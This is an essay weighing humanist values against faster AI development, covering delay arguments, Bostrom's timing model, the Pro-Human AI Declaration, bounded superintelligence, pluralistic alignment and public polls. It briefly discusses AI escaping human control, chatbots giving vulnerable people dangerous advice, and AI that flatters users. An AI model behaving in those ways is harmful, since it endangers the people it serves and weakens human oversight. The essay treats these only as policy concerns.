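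In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But a batch of AI papers covered a range of topics 4.63 per cent narrower than a batch of other papers, apparently because AI work moved towards subjects with plenty of data. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so this can't have narrowed science as a whole by much. Most of the AI methods are also older than chatbots. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher for novelty. Both results could be true, since a paper can be original and still be about a crowded subject.

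AI can also draw scientists away from crowded subjects by supplying data they lacked. In July 2021, AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures then grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no sign yet of a similar increase in early drug development.

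## What these values imply for decisions about advanced AI

Suppose humanists are right that making art, seeing for oneself why something is true and being needed are all valuable for their own sake. A government that agreed with them would still have to decide whether to let companies build more powerful AI, because knowing that something is valuable doesn't settle what to give up for it. For example, friendship is also valuable for its own sake, but people still move away from their friends for work.

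### Limits, weights and reasons to wait

A value can set a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. For example, surgeons may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a coalition drew up in New Orleans in January 2026 and published in March, treats human control of AI as such a limit, calling it "non-negotiable". Such limits are hard to weaken through bargaining, but whoever accepts one has to keep it even when the consequences are terrible, so it makes sense to have few.

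A value can also be one consideration among others. A council that wants to build flats on a park weighs the football pitches against the families who need homes, and sometimes it builds the flats. Most people treat old skills this way, and few opposed tractors on the grounds that they ended ploughing with horses. The danger is that a modest good can be outweighed every time. A city that decides about each park separately may end up with no parks, even though nobody chose that outcome.

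Finally, a value can be a reason to delay an irreversible action. If the owner of a medieval barn isn't sure whether to demolish it, they can wait and still demolish it next year, but they can't get it back once it's gone. Even people who doubt that the barn is worth more than whatever would replace it have this reason to wait, as long as they think it might be.

### What waiting is worth

An example shows when delay makes sense. Suppose that keeping a future led by humans is worth 100. Handing over to machines is equally likely to be worth 200 or 0, so it is worth 100 on average. Waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 5.

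| | If the machine future is worth 200 | If it is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep a human-led future** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Hand over now** | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| **Wait and find out which it is** | 195 | 95 | 145 |
| **Wait and learn nothing** | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Someone who waits and learns whether the machine future is good can hand over if it is and refuse if it isn't. That raises the average to 150, or 145 after subtracting 5 for the delay. Someone who waits and learns nothing faces the same gamble and has lost 5. If the new evidence is imperfect and is right with probability p, waiting is worth 100p + 45, so it beats deciding now only if the evidence is right more than 55 per cent of the time.

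The case for delay also depends on the handover being permanent. If people could take control back from the machines with a loss of 5, they should hand it over at once. They would get 200 if it went well and 95 if it didn't, an average of 147.5, which is slightly better than waiting.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had found that it caused severe birth defects. Kelsey's delay saved many American children, but the evidence came from people elsewhere who had taken the drug. People may also learn some of what they need to know about AI only from those who use it first. If one country filled its schools with AI and another didn't, both could learn from the difference. But countries couldn't test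 a superintelligence this way if a failure in one would kill people in all of them.

Some of the relevant facts might well become known within a few decades, such as whether children who grow up with AI still learn to think for themselves, but others might not. Whether a worthy successor should replace us is also partly a question of values, and Peter Singer and Bernard Williams could have agreed on every fact about the machines and still disagreed about it. People might also change while they waited. After a lifetime in the Machine, Vashti in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" would confidently give an answer that would have horrified her grandmother.

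The example also assumes a single moment of decision, but a craft or a language disappears gradually and is lost for good only when the last person who could teach it dies. In such cases, making sure there are always enough teachers serves the same purpose as delaying the decision.

### A ban with conditions

The Pro-Human AI Declaration would prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A short statement from October 2025, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, used nearly the same words. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls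 the movement behind the Declaration an "immune response" to a reckless race to replace humans.

Neither condition covers what humanists in particular fear losing. A safe and popular superintelligence would meet both, just as soma is safe enough and popular in *Brave New World*. But the ban is only one of 33 principles, and others come closer to the humanist complaint. Under these, AI should not "supplant the foundational relationships that give life meaning", companies should not deprive children of experiences they need to develop, and nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". If developers obeyed that last principle, the question of a worthy successor would never arise, because nobody would build a candidate.

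The ban could easily outlast the reasons for it. The Declaration doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, so a determined minority could prevent one for ever. In the waiting example, a delay that never ends has the same result as a refusal, and people also bear the burden of waiting.

### The people who die in the meantime

The most serious objection to delay is that people are dying of things that AI might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it than like the Russian roulette other writers have compared it to.

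His simplest calculation considers only the life expectancy of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone at once, their expected remaining life would be (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

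People could also wait while researchers made the system safer, so Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should accept a 97 per cent risk. In his model, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile if research in that year reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The first year removes four percentage points, so it is worth waiting, and the best wait is about three years by his formula. If research removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in his model would be to launch immediately.

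The 2.5 per cent figure seems too high for a short delay. It comes from spreading everybody's deaths evenly over time, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, the best wait in the same case rises from about three years to more than eight.

A humanist could also ask what those 1,400 years would be like. Bostrom's formula lets the quality of life rise after superintelligence, but it also works if quality falls. If each year were worth only a tenth as much as a year is now, the acceptable risk would still be about 71 per cent. With so many extra years, the loss of art and purpose hardly changes the result if it is treated as one weight among others. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, however, the acceptable risk is 33 per cent, and there would be no gain at all if each year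 were worth two-thirds as much as now. So the argument depends on very long lives, and on the assumption that enough years of a poor life are worth more than a shorter good one. A humanist who would refuse a thousand years on soma rejects that assumption.

Bostrom considers only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In his reply, *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. That is harsh, because Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years to test it, because each month of safety work should achieve most at that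 stage.

This advice suits the risk of catastrophe better than the losses that humanists fear. A laboratory might discover within a year that a system was dangerous, but it couldn't learn in that time whether a generation with nothing useful to do would find life worth living. Mathematicians also lost their open problems as soon as machines could solve them, and a pause before wider release would not have undone that loss.

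Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that research could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects. Chips could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ended. A government might need a frightening amount of surveillance to enforce a ban.

He also observes that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from speed, while the healthy and comfortable would lose least by waiting. This should trouble humanists, since many of those who write about what AI would take away have good health and absorbing work. A woman with motor neurone disease could fairly ask why she should die to protect somebody else's sense of purpose, and telling her that struggle gives life meaning would be a poor answer.

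A better answer is that nobody knows whether her cure requires superintelligence. Narrower systems already help design drugs. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most patients. But trials would also delay a superintelligence's cures, unless regulators trusted it enough to waive them.

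### Whether being pro-human means going faster

Some people think humanists have the word "pro-human" backwards. In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, Siefring argues that the most pro-human societies adopted new tools, such as the printing press, electricity and antibiotics, and governed them wisely. He points out that AI can help doctors find cancers earlier and give a child in a struggling school the private tuition that only rich families used to be able to afford. He accepts that some risks need safeguards, but says "precaution cannot become paralysis".

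He is right about the child, and opposing her tutor would go against humanism's concern for people like her. But his examples support particular uses of AI, not faster AI development in general. The software that helps her learn by explaining fractions can also do her homework for her, which doesn't help her learn. People could support bringing the tutor into schools this year and still want a decade to think about superintelligence.

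His historical comparison is also weaker than it looks. The printing press produced far more books, but people still had to write and read them, and antibiotics didn't compete with the patients who took them. Siefring says that AI "is not a rival to humanity" but a tool. That describes the tutor well, but the two sides disagree about whether it would also describe a superintelligence. He judges technology by whether it expands health, knowledge, productivity and opportunity. People in Huxley's World State are healthy and productive, so two of those four criteria would give them no grounds for objecting to it.

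### A bounded tool

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants AI to help find cures without people handing control to it. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes extremely capable systems that are "subordinate" and "controllable", mostly work on particular problems, and have limited freedom to act alone. "Humans matter more than AI," he writes. His best example is medicine, where a Microsoft system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors solved about 20 per cent, though they had to work without colleagues or reference books. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company would give up some capability to keep people in control.

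That sacrifice is also the plan's main weakness, because a company that accepts limits may lose to one that doesn't. Suleyman admits that less safe systems might develop faster, and that solving this will take coordination between companies and governments. He also writes that nobody he has met in industry or research has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. A narrow system should be easier to contain, but it may not count as superintelligence.

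An AI tool that stayed under control might still not protect what humanists care about. A system that only proved theorems would be as narrow as Suleyman wants, but it would have upset mathematicians as much as Claude did. Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and "feel supported". He says it should support human connection, not replace it, but a companion that knows someone's whole life is not a tool for one problem. Max, the chatbot that Celeste treats as a boyfriend, appeals to her partly because it is perfectly subordinate.

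In a forum discussion that shares the essay's title, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a commenter raises the opposite worry. If people took "humans matter more than AI" as a reason to ignore machines altogether, and some machines turned out to have experiences, people could mistreat them on an enormous scale. A humanist can accept this point, since caring more about one's own family does not excuse cruelty to strangers.

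### AI for many ways of life

Another proposal, pluralistic alignment, concerns whose values an AI should serve. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and pluralistic alignment aims to do this for people who want different things. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three versions in 2024. If a man asks whether to move his mother into a care home, an AI following the first version would set out the range of reasonable answers. Under the second, it would answer from a point of view he chooses, such as a Catholic or Confucian one. Under the third, over many such conversations, it would give each answer about as often as people in his society would.

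These versions can conflict. If most people in his society think daughters should look after their parents at home, an AI that gave each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it would usually give that answer, but a reader of Mill would want to hear the others.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should stay safe and also actively support human flourishing, which they take to include health, purpose, character and close relationships. An AI can avoid every listed harm and still flatter people or waste their time. They compare work on AI safety to psychology in the twentieth century, when psychologists learned much more about mental illness than about living well. The 16 co-authors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

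The obvious danger is paternalism, which Laukkonen and colleagues discuss at length. An AI with hidden views about the good life could push a billion people towards them in the name of kindness. Their answer is to let users and communities choose the goals. One person can ask an AI to hold him to drinking less, and another can have one that just answers questions. They contrast "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition", and want many centres of oversight instead of a single company or institution deciding for everyone.

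This would suit value pluralists, but individual consent protects only some of what they value. As with the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, what helps each person can leave everyone with less variety. Even if everybody chose an AI that suited them, the local choir could still close. It is also unclear how much people have chosen their goals if they worked them out in conversation with the AI that will pursue them. Mill thought people became who they were by making choices. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah applies this idea to AI in an essay in The Humanist Review's *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of a magazine that Microsoft publishes.

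### Activities kept for people

People could also let AI develop but reserve some activities for themselves. Chess players do this by custom when they forbid engines during a game. Terence Tao's proposal to regard a proof as incomplete until a person can explain it would do something similar for mathematics. In August 2025 an Illinois law barred AI from conducting therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Joseph Weizenbaum would have reserved the work of judges as well as therapy.

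Custom is enough when the people who give up the machine's help are the ones who lose out. A choir that refuses synthetic voices harms nobody, but the Illinois law burdens patients, including some who can't afford a therapist or who face months on a waiting list. The law may be right, since chatbots have given vulnerable people dangerous advice, but that safety concern would weaken as chatbots improved. The humanist reason would have to be that a patient needs another person to know what she has been through, and it is hard to see why the state should overrule a patient who disagrees.

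The case for rules that reserve some activities for humans is probably strongest in childhood. Children can't yet judge what they will lose by skipping the effort, and the studies of programmers and other learners suggest that people don't acquire a skill when they hand the task to AI. Ten-year-olds also lose little if their school keeps AI out of writing lessons, because they can use it for the rest of their lives.

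Competition makes it hard for adults to keep some work reserved for people. If one architect draws every building by hand, her clients will wait longer and pay more, and most of them will go elsewhere. If all architects agreed to draw by hand, she would no longer face that pressure, but clients would still wait longer and pay more, and they might reasonably call the agreement a cartel.

### Who may decide

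A few companies now make most of these decisions. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of frontier AI firms have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but that Donald Trump has resisted because he fears China would gain an advantage.

It might seem obvious that elected governments should decide instead. But many liberals think there is a kind of reason on which even an elected government should not act. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1978 that a government should be neutral about what makes a life good. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

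1. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good.
2. A state forces its laws on all of them.
3. It should therefore justify its laws by reasons that don't depend on one view of the good life.
4. The claim that AI would make life less meaningful depends on such a view.

So a state should not restrict AI on that ground. Celeste's son thinks love involves compromise, and he may be right, but a law that banned AI companions for this reason would force his opinion on his mother. The state could still stop the company from selling her conversations without imposing his view, because she has a reason to want privacy whatever she thinks about love.

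The usual reply is that leaving AI unrestricted also imposes a way of life. When most people bought cars, shops moved to the edge of town, and people who would have preferred to walk had to drive, though no one had ordered them to. Someone who would like to do without AI may likewise find that employers expect her to use it and that her friends would rather talk to their AI companions. In *From Universities to the Vatican, the AI Backlash Can't Be Ignored*, vanden Heuvel (2026) writes that the public "didn't vote for any of this".

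Liberals have an answer in John Rawls, who distinguished neutral aims from neutral effects and thought that states could be expected to achieve only the first. Every law helps some ways of life and hurts others, and a government that permits cars isn't telling people they ought to drive. This is a fair distinction, but governments do more than permit AI. They approve its power stations, decide whether companies may train it on novels without paying the novelists, and buy it for schools. When they do these things to beat China or raise output, they are ranking some goods above others too. So doing nothing is not neutral, but it doesn't follow that a state may impose the humanists' view instead.

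In "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), Dworkin argued that a government may pay for art to keep a rich range of possibilities open to later generations, without deciding which of them anyone should choose. The same reasoning could justify paying for orchestras, courses in navigating without satellites, or mathematicians who study proofs that machines have already found. It also fits the argument for delay, because people who inherit a living practice can still abandon it. But it supports subsidies much better than bans, because a ban removes a possibility.

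Towns and states are already making some decisions about AI. Vanden Heuvel reports that voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the first American referendum against data centres in April 2026. Maine's legislature approved a statewide ban the same month, but the governor vetoed it. Concerns about electricity bills and water supplies explain much of this resistance, so it is little evidence of people's views on meaning. Local votes let places differ, as Nozick hoped communities would, but they can't decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. A town that refused a data centre would still have to live with whatever AI was developed elsewhere.

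Even a national vote would bind billions of people who had no part in it. In Microsoft's magazine, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues that most AI governance rests on Western assumptions, and proposes a Confucian foundation. A family in Lagos that needs a doctor may weigh delaying advanced AI differently from a voter in Ohio who already has one.

### What the polls measured

Polls show that most Americans don't want AI to develop at its present pace. The AP-NORC Center questioned 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same overall figure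 for February, 63 per cent. Pew also let people say that they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of attitudes to AI. The wording of the question changed the numbers, but in all five, more people were negative than positive. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

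CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll which found that Americans want AI to slow down but not to stop. They are more hostile to superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The Future of Life Institute's own polling found that 83 per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but this is weaker evidence because the institute campaigns for that principle and few people seem likely to disagree with it.

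None of these results shows that the public shares the humanist complaint. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because she expects to lose her job as a lorry driver, or because she fears that AI will escape human control. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said the government should give high priority to human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A safe AI and a generous income would address both concerns without giving anyone a sense of purpose.

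Pollsters also rarely ask people what they would give up for control over AI. In the same poll, about half of Americans called promoting innovation very or extremely important, but they didn't have to choose between innovation and control. People's use of AI doesn't show which they would choose either. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to be more afraid of the future it will bring. They may use it because they like it, or because everybody else does.

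People also disagree about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent chose state governments and 24 per cent chose Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Pollsters could test the humanist argument by asking people what they would still want human beings to do if AI were under control and their own income were secure. They could also ask how many years people would wait for a cancer drug to keep humans doing those things. The same person might answer differently before and after a cancer diagnosis.
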